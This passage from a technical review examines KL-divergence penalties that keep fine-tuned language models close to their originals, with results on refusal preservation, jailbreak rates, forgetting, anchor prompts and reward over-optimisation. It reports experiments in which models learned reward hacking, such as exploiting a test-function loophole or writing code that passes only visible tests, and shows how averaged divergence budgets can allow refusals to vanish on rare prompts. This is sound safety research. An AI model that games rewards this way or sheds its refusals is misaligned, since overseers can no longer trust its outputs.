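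The jailbreak results were much less favourable. Averaged over training lengths, attacks on the mathematics-trained Llama model succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time with the penalty and 8.5 per cent with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The penalty's rate was the highest of the six objectives, and its 95 per cent confidence interval did not overlap with that of supervised fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the penalty substantially limits vulnerability, because vulnerability grew more slowly with it as training lengthened, but the averages do not support so strong a conclusion.

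This study tests only one coefficient, 0.001, so it can't show whether a larger penalty would have preserved refusals better. If the code averaged both terms over tokens, a penalty this small would barely affect the optimum. The printed formula subtracts the penalty from a loss that training minimises, which would reward divergence from the reference model. That is probably a misprint, given how stable the questionnaire answers were, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The safest conclusion is that stable answers to personality questions are weak evidence of stable refusals.

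### Divergence on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

A penalty on the training data can protect other behaviour only if divergence on that data tracks damage elsewhere. *RL's Razor* is the main evidence that it does. Its often-quoted fit of R² = 0.96 comes from a small three-layer image classifier, first trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The researchers then fine-tuned it to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so that "2" was a correct answer for a picture of an 8. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

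Across about 500 runs per method, with different learning rates, schedules and stopping points, forgetting plotted against forward KL followed a single curve. Reverse KL fitted almost as well, with a fit of 0.93. Measures of change in the weights or internal activations fitted much worse, with values between 0.34 and 0.58.

The fit was weaker for language models, at 0.71. The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They did not test whether the models refused harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the fit extends to refusals.

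The researchers also used the classifier for a more direct test. Many sets of labels are correct for the parity task, and they could calculate the set closest to what the network already predicted. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, while supervised training on arbitrary correct labels, such as "0" for every even digit, caused more. This makes a causal role for divergence more plausible, because the two kinds of supervised training differed only in how far the labels were from the network's existing predictions. It also suggests that choosing training answers close to the model's own can partly substitute for a penalty.

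Reinforcement learning largely keeps the model close to the original even without a penalty. The reinforcement-learning runs in *RL's Razor* used no KL penalty, yet they moved less and forgot less than supervised runs with similar performance on the new task. The model trains on its own answers, so it mostly changes how often it writes things it already writes. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well, which suggests that the source of the data is the cause.

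The paper gives a proof for rewards of 0 or 1. Each round of training has two steps:

1. Remove the wrong answers from the current policy and rescale the rest, as in the filtered model described earlier.
2. Move the policy as close to that distribution as the network allows.

Repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy nearest the starting model, although at λ = 0 the objective alone does not favour that policy over other always-correct ones. The proof assumes that the policies a network can represent form a particular kind of convex family. This is generally not true of real networks, so the proof explains a tendency but does not set a limit.

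*Retaining by Doing* tested the penalty's contribution by comparing GRPO with λ = 0.05 and λ = 0. The two settings gave a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. The tests for forgetting included two safety datasets. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch, which takes less compute than full reinforcement learning.

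These findings help to interpret Elcock and colleagues' results on four models, where reinforcement learning shifted behaviour by 1.53 points on average and supervised fine-tuning without a penalty shifted it by 4.96. Only 3 of 60 results clearly shifted under reinforcement learning, compared with 18 under supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning runs included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.005, and training on the model's own answers is probably the more important reason for the difference. The learning rate, which was two to four times higher in the supervised runs, also contributed to an unknown extent. *Retaining by Doing* found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning but also reduced performance on the new task.

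*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) provides a counterexample to the link between divergence and forgetting. A model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill than a supervised one, even though its outputs had diverged further in KL. The supervised model had reorganised more of its circuits, the groups of attention heads that carry out particular tasks. Two models with the same measured divergence can therefore have forgotten different amounts, and a penalty computed only from output probabilities can't distinguish them.

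### Using λ as a dial

Elcock and colleagues call the coefficient a tunable lever between unconstrained change and preservation. Both sweeps of λ in supervised fine-tuning support the general direction of this claim, but specific values of λ do not transfer between studies. At λ = 0.1, average drift had fallen by 19 per cent in Elcock and colleagues' experiment, while broad misalignment had fallen by about 90 per cent in Kaczér and colleagues'. One figure cannot be converted into the other, because one team updated all the model's weights and the other trained an adapter, and they used different data and different measures of harm.

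A developer who wants to preserve refusals should therefore choose λ by measuring both refusals and accuracy on the new task. The sweep needs repeating when the dataset changes, preferably with several seeds. If no coefficient gives acceptable results on both measures, a finer search may not help. The swapped arithmetic suggests that some tasks conflict with the reference model on the training text, where a penalty hinders learning the task as well as limiting drift. Computing the penalty on separate prompts or selected tokens can avoid this conflict.

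Another approach is to penalise only one kind of change. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained a model on number sequences written by a teacher with a malicious system prompt. The trained model gave malicious replies 29.55 per cent of the time, although the numbers had no visible connection with malice. The researchers then used a fixed set of test answers to measure how far the model had moved in the direction associated with the malicious prompt, and penalised only movement beyond set limits. The rate fell to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The model can still change in other ways, but the developer must know which trait to guard against, because the method derives the direction from a prompt that expresses that trait.

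## Choosing the prompts and tokens on which the penalty acts

To keep the penalty from working against the task on the same text, developers can compute it on separate prompts:

total loss = L(task examples) + λ · KL(anchor prompts),

where the anchor prompts represent the behaviour they want to keep. They can also stay with the training examples and penalise changes to only some of the tokens. Either choice can affect the outcome as much as λ does.

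### Separate prompts for the behaviour at risk

In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of using a small set of examples to protect a model's good behaviour during fine-tuning. The set was less than a quarter of the size of the task data and left out many situations in which the behaviour could fail. The methods were:

- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight;
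- penalising the KL divergence between the new and original models on the examples;
- penalising changes in the model's internal activations on them;
- removing the part of each task update that lies along the examples' own gradient;
- running DPO on pairs of good and bad answers alongside the task;
- Safe LoRA, which edits the trained adapter so that its changes stay within directions associated with safety training;
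- O-LoRA, which learns the task and the good behaviour in two adapters that change the model in separate directions.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep it well behaved on all other subjects. The harmful advice stands in for any behaviour that a developer wants in only one context. The protective set had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A language model scored each reply out of 100, and replies below 80 counted as misaligned because Qwen3-8B never scored lower before this fine-tuning.

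The team varied the strength of each method and plotted how well the model learned to give bad medical advice against how often its general replies stayed aligned. Simply mixing in the examples slightly lowered general alignment. Giving the examples more weight raised alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, and training longer with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further. Results varied little between runs. Kaczér and colleagues also protected general behaviour by applying a penalty on the harmful medical examples themselves, but the two teams scored misalignment differently, so their percentages aren't comparable.

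The other experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at arithmetic but also began to confirm wrong answers, including wrong claims about capital cities and medicine that it could correct when asked directly. The protective examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

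The KL penalty again did well, as did the penalty on internal activations, but removing part of each update worked best. This ranking is weak evidence because, with six seeds per method, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide. The medical experiment gives stronger support for the KL penalty.

### Why the penalty can beat extra examples

A reader of the post was surprised that the KL penalty beat mixing by so much. If the protective answers come from the original model, the reader argued, penalising KL on them should only increase their effective share of the training data. For forward KL, the algebra supports this:

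KL(π₀ ‖ π) = −Σ π₀(y) ln π(y) + Σ π₀(y) ln π₀(y).

The forward KL divergence equals the new model's average cross-entropy on answers that the reference model writes, minus the reference model's entropy. The entropy does not depend on the new model, so training on these answers with weight λ has the same average gradient as a forward KL penalty with coefficient λ.

Azarbal and colleagues replied that their protective answers did not come from the original model. Mixing taught the model the patterns of that dataset, while the penalty kept it close to its own earlier behaviour. For example, the original model might open a reply with "Sorry" 99 per cent of the time, while the dataset's answer opens with "Unfortunately". Cross-entropy pushes the model towards "Unfortunately" from the first step, whereas the KL penalty has no gradient until the model's predictions change. The dataset was also flawed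 because it consisted of preference pairs, and some of the preferred answers were good only in comparison with the rejected ones.

They agreed that it would be worth repeating the experiment with answers from the original model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison on a different problem in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They used supervised fine-tuning to teach models one of two habits, mentioning goblins or writing code that passes only the visible tests, always under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They then tested for each habit under other system prompts. One version of the training added a forward KL penalty on prompts with no system message, and another added answers that the original model had written to such prompts. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the habit under other system prompts.

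| Model and habit | No protection | Forward KL | Original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 39.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, test-passing code | 69.5 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 50.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, test-passing code | 87.1 | 24.5 | 25.0 |

Sampled answers and the penalty protected the models almost equally well, as expected from the algebra. Sampled answers save memory, because the developer can generate them once and then train without the reference model loaded. The penalty is less noisy, because it compares all the next-token probabilities instead of one sampled token.

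### How close the prompts must be

A protective set may work only for behaviour close to what it contains. In the arithmetic experiment, Azarbal and colleagues found that only examples about greatest common divisors, not those from more distant subjects, kept the model from confirming wrong answers about greatest common divisors.

They studied this further by training a Gemma model on an artificial task, naming a colour for each combination of a point and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories, such as foods, animals and emotions, and the model reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned it to use different colours for words about positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word and little else. Adding five words from one category often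 restored accuracy in other categories too. Accuracy was hardest to protect on negative emotions, the category closest to the new task, while accuracy on random strings recovered after a single example word.

This task used extra examples and no KL penalty, so it shows only how coverage affects protection. It still suggests that the behaviour most similar to the new task needs the most anchor prompts. For example, a developer fine-tuning a chemistry assistant should probably include many dangerous chemistry questions rather than rely on a general set of harmful requests.

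### The same questions without the system prompt

Zhao and colleagues also tested a penalty in reinforcement learning, where the anchor prompts differed from the training prompts only in the system message. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model could define its own test function, and any function that ran without an error earned as much reward as a correct solution.

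The model generated its training answers under a system prompt that described an expert Python programmer. The penalty was the reverse KL from the original model, computed on separate answers that the model generated without a system prompt. The formula uses the same symbol for the questions in both terms, so both sets of answers apparently responded to the same programming problems. For comparison, the researchers tried an ordinary KL penalty under the programmer prompt. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05.

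| Training | Average accuracy under four system prompts | Highest rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Penalty under the programmer prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| Penalty with no system message | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties removed the exploit, but only the penalty with no system message kept the gain in accuracy. The accuracy gap between them was a modest four percentage points, or about six of the 150 test problems per run, and each method had three seeds.

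The researchers then varied the weight of the new penalty from 0.01 to 1 and found that a small weight was enough to prevent most hacking. Under the four test prompts, hacking never rose above 0.7 per cent. Under a fifth prompt, which described the loophole and gave permission to use it, the rate was 7.6 per cent at a weight of 0.01 and fell as the weight grew. Larger weights also lowered accuracy towards the level seen with the ordinary penalty.

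The comparison may be unfair to the ordinary penalty, because it includes results for that penalty at only one weight. A smaller weight might have preserved more of the accuracy. The two weights of 0.05 may also differ in strength, because GRPO's built-in penalty usually uses the k3 estimator.

The new penalty did not remove the habits that supervised fine-tuning taught directly. Under the training prompt, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61 per cent of replies and wrote test-passing code 74 per cent of the time, slightly more than without the penalty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning differs because the model must find an exploit by chance before training can reward it, and the penalty makes finding one less likely. Good behaviour on the anchor prompts is therefore weak evidence about prompts that the penalty does not cover.

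### Replaying older text

Developers can also protect a model by training it on some of its old data again, which is called replay. Ouyang and colleagues did this at OpenAI when their reinforcement learning lowered scores on public language benchmarks. Their full objective was

average reward − β · KL + γ · (average log-probability of pretraining text),

where γ sets the weight of the replayed text. They found this more effective than simply raising β. It reduced the losses on the benchmarks, in several cases raising scores above those of the original GPT-3, with little effect on human preferences or safety. A likely reason is that their KL penalty acted on answers to customers' prompts. Raising β would have held back the intended changes to those answers, with only an indirect effect on the abilities that the benchmarks measure.

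Most developers who fine-tune an open model can't copy this exactly, because the model's pretraining data is usually unpublished. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used public web text instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, and added a reverse KL penalty. In their formula, the penalty acts on the task's examples, while the web text gets an ordinary next-token loss.

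The table averages results over four model sizes, five tasks and seven seeds. "Forgetting" is the fall in the average score on six tests of general ability, and "gain" is the improvement on the new task, both in points. The runs in the last two columns add one passage of web text for each training example.

| λ | Forgetting | Gain | Forgetting with replay | Gain with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
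| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Without replay or a KL penalty, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model. Replay cut average forgetting by about two-thirds and barely changed the gain on the new task. The KL penalty alone would need a λ somewhere above 0.001 to reduce forgetting at least as much, and at 0.01 the gain had fallen by more than a quarter. Combining a λ of 0.001 with replay of three passages per example reduced forgetting to 2.0 points, but seven passages gave no further average improvement.

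Replay takes more computation than the KL penalty. Replaying one passage per example doubles the computation, and replaying three quadruples it. The KL penalty requires an extra pass through the reference model, which raises the computation for ordinary full fine-tuning to about 1.5 times its usual amount. LoRA saves the memory for a second copy of the model but still requires the extra pass, although Riemer and colleagues expect little overhead with it.

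The tests covered knowledge, programming, instruction-following and truthfulness, but not refusal of harmful requests. Ordinary web text contains few examples of a chatbot declining such requests, so replaying it may preserve refusals less well than general knowledge. The researchers also tried replaying text that the model had generated, but it was too repetitive to help much. Zhao and colleagues had better results with self-generated text, possibly because they gave the model varied prompts.

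### Penalising the tokens of a refusal

Token-selective methods usually keep the training examples but apply the penalty to only part of each prediction. PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on words that a safety-trained model uses when it refuses.

To find these words for Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers gave harmful questions to its safety-trained version. At each position in the replies, they subtracted each token's probability under the base model from its probability under the safety-trained model. The average difference for token v is its safety weight, d(v). They kept the 50 tokens with the highest weights, which include "I", "cannot" and "provide".

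These tokens strongly affect refusals. Adding 5 to their logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) cut the base model's rate of harmful answers from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent. Adding 5 to the logits of random tokens gave a rate of 35 per cent.

PACT's penalty compares two distributions over the safety tokens at each position in an answer. The one for the reference model is

p₀(v) = π₀(v) · d(v) / Σ π₀(u) · d(u),

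where the sum runs over the safety tokens u. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus 3 · KL(p₀ ‖ p), averaged over positions, where p is the new model's distribution over the same tokens, without the weights d(v).

This penalty is not zero when the new model equals the reference. Suppose two safety tokens are equally likely and one has twice the weight of the other. Then p₀ is 2/3 and 1/3, while p is 1/2 and 1/2, which gives a KL of 0.057 nats. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards the most heavily weighted words from the start, which may help explain why some models ended up safer than before fine-tuning. If the code also rescales p to sum to one, the penalty does not depend on the total probability of the safety tokens. The model could then move most of its probability to a compliant word outside the set without increasing the penalty, provided the safety tokens kept their proportions.

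PACT also changes the reference. In a harmful training example, the reference model's input includes the beginning of a compliant answer, which makes the model less likely to refuse at the next token. Wang and colleagues therefore blend its logits with those it produces from the same partial answer without the prompt. They use this blend mainly near the start of the answer, where refusals usually begin.

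They added the parts of the method one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news stories. One-tenth of the training examples were harmful. The last column gives the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
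| With safety weights | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With the blended reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| With less blending later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Choosing the tokens helped much less than changing the reference. The rate was 13.5 per cent with the complete method, compared with 95 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 7 per cent before training. When the task was school mathematics, PACT reduced the rate from 94.5 to 29.5 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 81.7 to 80.9 per cent. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PACT took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory.

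Safety token regularisation is simpler. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, chose the words "I", "cannot" and "can't" by hand, often using only one of them in an experiment. Their penalty is the squared change in the chosen tokens' logits:

total loss = L + λ · average over positions of Σ ( ℓ₀(v) − ℓ(v) )²,

where ℓ₀(v) and ℓ(v) are the logits of token v under the original and new models.

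Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with an adapter of rank 32 raised the rate of harmful responses from zero to 31.7 per cent without the penalty, but the rate stayed at zero when the penalty acted on "I". After training on 100 highly harmful examples, the rate was 62.3 per cent without the penalty and zero with it. In another test, λ = 1 raised the loss on held-out task examples from 0.79 to 0.80. Each training step took 1.34 times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

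The formula alone doesn't explain these results, because a token's probability depends on the other logits as well as its own. Suppose "I" has a logit of 10, "Sure" has a logit of 5 and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probability of "I" is then 99.3 per cent. Raising the logit of "Sure" to 15 cuts this to 0.7 per cent, but the penalty on "I" remains zero. Bach and Tran also found that penalising randomly chosen tokens made the model safer. All the logits come from the same internal layers, so holding a few of them steady probably limits changes throughout the network. If so, the method's success depends less on the choice of refusal words than its name suggests.

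### Certain and uncertain tokens

Other methods choose tokens by how uncertain the model is, usually to improve reasoning. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ π(v) ln π(v), which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

EKSFT, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, ranks the tokens in each batch by entropy and by KL from the reference. It masks a fixed share of the tokens with the highest values on either list. The model does not learn to imitate the masked tokens, and the penalty acts on them instead:

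total loss = L(unmasked) + λ · KL(masked) − λ_H · H(masked),

where λ_H is the weight of a bonus for keeping the model's predictions varied. On the first step every KL is zero, so only the entropy ranking carries any information.

The team trained two Qwen3 models on 3,000 mathematical solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.7 per cent on four competition tests with EKSFT and 41.0 per cent with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 per cent with EKSFT and 39.1 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, EKSFT's advantage was 1.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. Removing the KL term lowered the larger model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 47.2 to 42.2 per cent.

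The method requires the reference model's full next-token distribution at every position, and it does not train the model directly on the masked tokens. This could be a serious drawback when a few unfamiliar tokens contain everything the model is supposed to learn, as in the swapped arithmetic that Kaczér and colleagues tested. The experiments did not measure refusals.

The prioritised KL penalty does almost the opposite with uncertain tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, argue that a model should explore most freely where its reference is unsure. They multiply each token's log-ratio by

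J^b, where J = (H_max − H)/H_max.

Here H is the reference model's entropy at that point, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and b controls how quickly the penalty fades as uncertainty grows. Calculating J requires only the reference model's probabilities, so it should add little computation.

Researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Most of its errors came at a few tokens where it had to decide whether to copy the eighth digit. The original model was unusually uncertain there, and an ordinary penalty kept pulling the new model back to the original's choices. With the modified penalty at b = 150, the model learned to make the right choices more reliably and solved more problems.

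Values of b from 10 to 500 also beat the ordinary penalty, but only slightly and with wide error margins. At b = 10,000, performance collapsed. Even a token with J = 0.999 would then keep only 0.005 per cent of its penalty, so almost nothing would hold the model to its reference. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that one small model and a simple task provide limited evidence.

The same weighting could leave some refusals poorly protected. In a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and b = 150, a refusal word with a probability of 99 per cent would keep about half its penalty if one other word had the remaining probability. At 60 per cent, it would keep about one six-thousandth. The penalty would therefore almost vanish on borderline requests, which the original model refuses only some of the time.

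## What a small divergence can and cannot guarantee

If a good coefficient or an enforced budget keeps the KL divergence from the reference model small, anyone can calculate a limit on how much the probability of one behaviour on one prompt has changed. This guarantee weakens quickly when the code averages the divergence over many prompts, and it doesn't show that the remaining changes are harmless.

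### A floor under refusal

Take a single harmful request and sort every possible answer into refusals and compliant answers. Let p be the new model's probability of refusing and q the reference model's. As with correct and wrong answers earlier, the reverse KL splits into three parts, an identity that *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, also uses:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) + p · A + (1 − p) · B,

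where A is the divergence among the refusals and B the divergence among the compliant answers. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms, which are the KL between the refuse-or-comply probabilities, can't exceed the KL between whole answers. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that grouping outcomes never increases KL.

The table gives the smallest whole-answer divergence at which a model's refusal rate can fall from 99 per cent to a lower rate.

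| New refusal rate | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.1% | 4.59 | 6.78 |
| 0% | 4.61 | infinite |

A limit on the reverse KL therefore sets a minimum refusal rate. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the model must still refuse about 92 per cent of the time, and with 1 nat, about 64 per cent. Above 4.61 nats, there is no minimum. The adaptive controllers described earlier had targets of 6 and 8 nats, and either would let this model stop refusing altogether. A complete loss of refusal would exceed 8 nats only if the reference model complied less than once in about 3,000 attempts.

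Forward KL protects less against moderate drops in the refusal rate, because a drop to 50 per cent produces a divergence of 0.64 nats, compared with 1.61 for reverse KL. When refusals become rarer than 1 in 100, forward KL is the larger of the two, and any finite limit on it keeps the refusal rate above zero.

Many papers use a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, which *ThinkSafe* also derives. It limits the change in any probability to √(KL/2). At 0.14 nats, it would allow the probability of refusal to fall by 27 percentage points, whereas the exact calculation allows 9. At 2 nats, it allows any change. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) explains that any bound that adds one fixed gap to every probability is loose or useless for rare events such as safety failures.

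An alternative bound uses the reference model's own compliance rate. To compute it, a program samples answers from the reference model, calculates how many times more likely the new model is to give each one, and sorts them by that ratio. If the reference model complies 1 per cent of the time, the new model's compliance rate can't exceed the total probability it gives to the 1 per cent of reference answers with the highest ratios. Plotting this limit against the reference model's rate gives a single curve that applies to every behaviour, including ones nobody thought to test.

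Estimating the curve accurately can take many samples. The upper bound on the error grows with the largest ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If some answers have become 100 times as likely, the bound is still roughly 0.2 after a million samples, far above the 1 per cent in question. The actual error may be much smaller, but for a known behaviour such as refusal, testing the new model directly is easier.

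### Averaging over rare prompts

Training code usually averages the penalty over prompts. If a fraction f of the prompts are harmful requests, losing refusal on all of them can add as little as f × 4.61 nats to the average. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is harmful, that is 0.0046 nats. If the prompts used to compute the penalty include no harmful requests, losing refusal adds nothing to it.

If a fraction f of requests are harmful, an average budget of δ allows up to δ/f nats on those requests. With f at 1 in 1,000, even an average budget of 0.1 nats allows 100 nats on them, so it no longer guarantees a minimum refusal rate. Guaranteeing refusal above 90 per cent on those requests would require an average budget of 0.00014 nats.

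A change of 0.0046 nats would also be almost impossible to see on a chart. About 94 per cent of 64-prompt batches would contain no harmful request. If log-ratios vary by 2 nats between answers, as in the earlier example of noisy measurement, reducing the standard error to the size of the change would take about 190,000 answers.

Forward KL gives an infinite penalty for a complete loss of refusal, however rare the requests to be refused are, as long as the data include some. But it can give a small penalty for a loss so nearly complete that users would notice no difference. If these requests make up a fraction f = 1/1,000 of the data, reducing their refusal rate from 99 per cent to one in a million adds only 0.014 nats to the average divergence.

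Published guarantees also depend on the prompts. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) trains on the safe parts of each example and applies a reference KL to the unsafe parts. It proves a bound on how much more harmful the new model can be than the original. The bound depends on the safety classifier's errors and the size of the text chunks the classifier scores. Harmfulness here means the average rate of harmful answers over a given distribution of prompts, so a failure confined to rare prompts barely affects it. *ThinkSafe* states that its analysis does not establish that preservation carries over to different prompts.

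Divergence on ordinary prompts can still be informative. *RL's Razor*, for instance, found that it tended to track forgetting on other tasks, though the inequality does not imply this. A more reliable remedy is to include the at-risk requests in the penalty's data. If they make up a tenth of the anchor prompts, losing refusal on them raises the average divergence by at least 0.46 nats instead of 0.0046.

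### Over-optimisation inside the budget

Even when the budget covers the right prompts, it can permit bad changes. The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and called these scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on labels from this model, then trained GPT-3 models to score well with a proxy.

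The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial model, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

R = d · (α − β · ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the runs, and β is not a penalty coefficient. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out, so no single KL budget separates useful training from over-optimisation.

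Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty of various strengths. Runs that reached the same divergence had the same gold score with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping training early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings, and they tested it with only one policy size and one reward model size.

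Gao and colleagues' comparison of training methods shows another limit of KL as a measure. The simplest way to exploit a reward model is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. This gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers. Reinforcement learning diverged far more for a similar gain, so the same number of nats meant different amounts of over-optimisation for the two methods. They add that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with little divergence.

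Later work has found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found over-optimisation in nearly all the existing methods it tried when the penalty was weak. Its own method avoided the decline by settling at a √KL of about 5.5, again much like early stopping. The corresponding KL of about 30 nats is low for these methods but far above the 4.61 nats at which the lower bound on refusal disappears.

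The early-stopping result does not seem to hold for every way of using a penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared periodic resets of the reference model with a schedule that kept the original reference and divided the penalty coefficient by the round number. The two methods have the same optimum if every round converges. The schedule improved on a fixed coefficient, but resetting did better than both. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model was still accurate. How a model moves away from its starting point can therefore matter as well as how far it moves, and a larger total drift can go with a better gold score.

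### Rare answers with extreme rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is close to zero. The paper treats the proxy reward as an answer's true value plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

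Suppose the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of writing an answer with a reward above t. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion attempts. If fine-tuning raises their share to 1 per cent, keeping the relative probabilities of the other answers unchanged, the average reward rises by about 15 and the divergence is 0.15 nats. Raising the share of rewards above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Favouring ever rarer answers in this way can make the divergence arbitrarily small without reducing the gain.

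This doesn't work with a light-tailed reward. If the chance that the reward exceeds t is e^(−t), each of the same two changes raises the average reward by about 10 and increases the divergence by about 10 nats.

If the extreme scores are errors and true value is light-tailed, a model that barely diverges from the reference model must have almost the same average value, even if its reward is enormous. Its refusals would largely survive, since a divergence of 0.0003 nats can't lower a 99 per cent refusal rate by more than about a quarter of a percentage point, but the few answers that change could be dangerous.

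Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true value, loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They doubt that the error and true value are independent in practice, and suggest this is why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the change in average reward for one light-tailed case. If the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the change is at most σ · √(2 · KL). With σ at 1, a KL budget of 0.5 nats allows a change of at most 1.

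Current reward models have so far shown little sign of this failure. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models, and the distributions looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but could cover only a tiny part of the possible text. A policy that wrote the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points.

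The failure cannot occur when rewards are bounded, as are the 0-or-1 rewards common in mathematics and programming. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 3* reports that models in the Tülu 3 project learned mathematics from checkable rewards without getting worse at unrelated tasks. Bounding a reward can cause other problems, though. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent that would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward were clipped.

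A reader of the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that answers with extreme rewards would be easy to catch, because training has to produce such an answer before it can reinforce it. The post had said it could be impossible to tell a policy that earns such rewards from the reference model by watching it act, and its author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author still worries that future methods might optimise a reward without producing visible outliers.

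The same post suggests limiting how much the odds of any action can rise. A similar cap on whole answers would guarantee a limit on how common any group of answers could become. If no answer can become more than ten times as likely, answers that made up 1 per cent of the total can rise to at most 10 per cent, and a one-in-a-million answer to at most 1 in 100,000.

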